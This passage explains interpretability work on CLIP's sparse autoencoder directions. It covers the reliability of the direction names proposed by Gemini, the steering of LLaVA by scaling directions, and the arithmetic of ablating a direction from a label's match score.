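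The names were less reliable. The language model Gemini proposed them from the top images and the edited picture, and a reviewer rated 63% of 200 as good or great. A reader who tried the tool found a direction for what seemed to be casual photographs of trans women in nice dresses, which Gemini had named "Harmful stereotypes". Anyone who relied on the automatic names to audit CLIP would have reported a stereotype in the model, when the prejudice was in the name. The edited pictures make such errors easier to notice because anyone can compare a direction's name with its effect on the picture.

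Pach and colleagues steered a chatbot, LLaVA, by adjusting the strength of chosen directions in its CLIP encoder's output for every patch of a picture. As they lowered the direction for knives below zero in a photograph of a cutting board with knives and strawberries, LLaVA first described the knives as wooden utensils and then stopped mentioning them, but it still described the board and the strawberries. In a photograph of a desk, LLaVA similarly called a laptop a computer monitor and then left it out, but still mentioned the pencil holder. The intermediate answers suggest that other directions still carried some evidence of a utensil or a screen.

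They also measured the effect of adding a concept. They asked LLaVA to name what a picture showed in one word, then used CLIP's match score to compare that word with the images that most activate the chosen direction. For a blank white picture, raising each of 1,000 directions in turn increased the average score from 0.212 to 0.259. That increase is about half the difference between the average scores for random pairs of an image and a class name (0.185) and correct pairs (0.283). Results with ordinary ImageNet pictures were similar, though only ten directions were tested. The directions evidently affect what LLaVA writes, usually in the way their top images suggest. But LLaVA uses patch outputs from a layer before CLIP's last, so the experiment doesn't show that the same directions affect CLIP's own labels.

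### Whether a label depends on a direction

A direction can also help to rebuild the embedding without influencing any label. The autoencoder is trained to copy everything that varies between pictures, and many of the most active directions in Daujotas's autoencoder represented image borders, compression artefacts and slight differences in light. SpLiCE, by contrast, rebuilds embeddings poorly but keeps most of the zero-shot accuracy. How well a method rebuilds embeddings is therefore a poor guide to which directions a particular word depends on.

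For CLIP's final embedding, the dependence follows from a formula. Leaving aside the small effect of scaling the edited embedding back to length 1, removing direction $k$ lowers the match score with a text $v$ by

$$a_k\,(d_k\cdot v)$$

A direction raises the score for "kitchen" only if the picture activates it and it points partly towards the word's embedding. For example, if a direction that seems to represent aprons has an activation of 0.2 in a photograph of a workshop, and its dot product with the embedding of "kitchen" is 0.15, it adds 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03 to the score. In the invented example in the previous section, aprons raised the score of workshops by 0.04, so this direction would explain most of that increase.

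The drop of 0.03 follows from arithmetic, so ablation at this point can't confirm that the direction represents aprons. It might represent people standing at a workbench, who often wear aprons. The paired photographs suggested earlier, of one workshop with and without the apron, would settle this if the same person stood in both. If the activation falls from 0.2 to almost nothing when the apron comes off, the direction probably does represent aprons. If it hardly changes, the direction represents something else in the scene, and removing it would hide the wrong label without changing the association with aprons.
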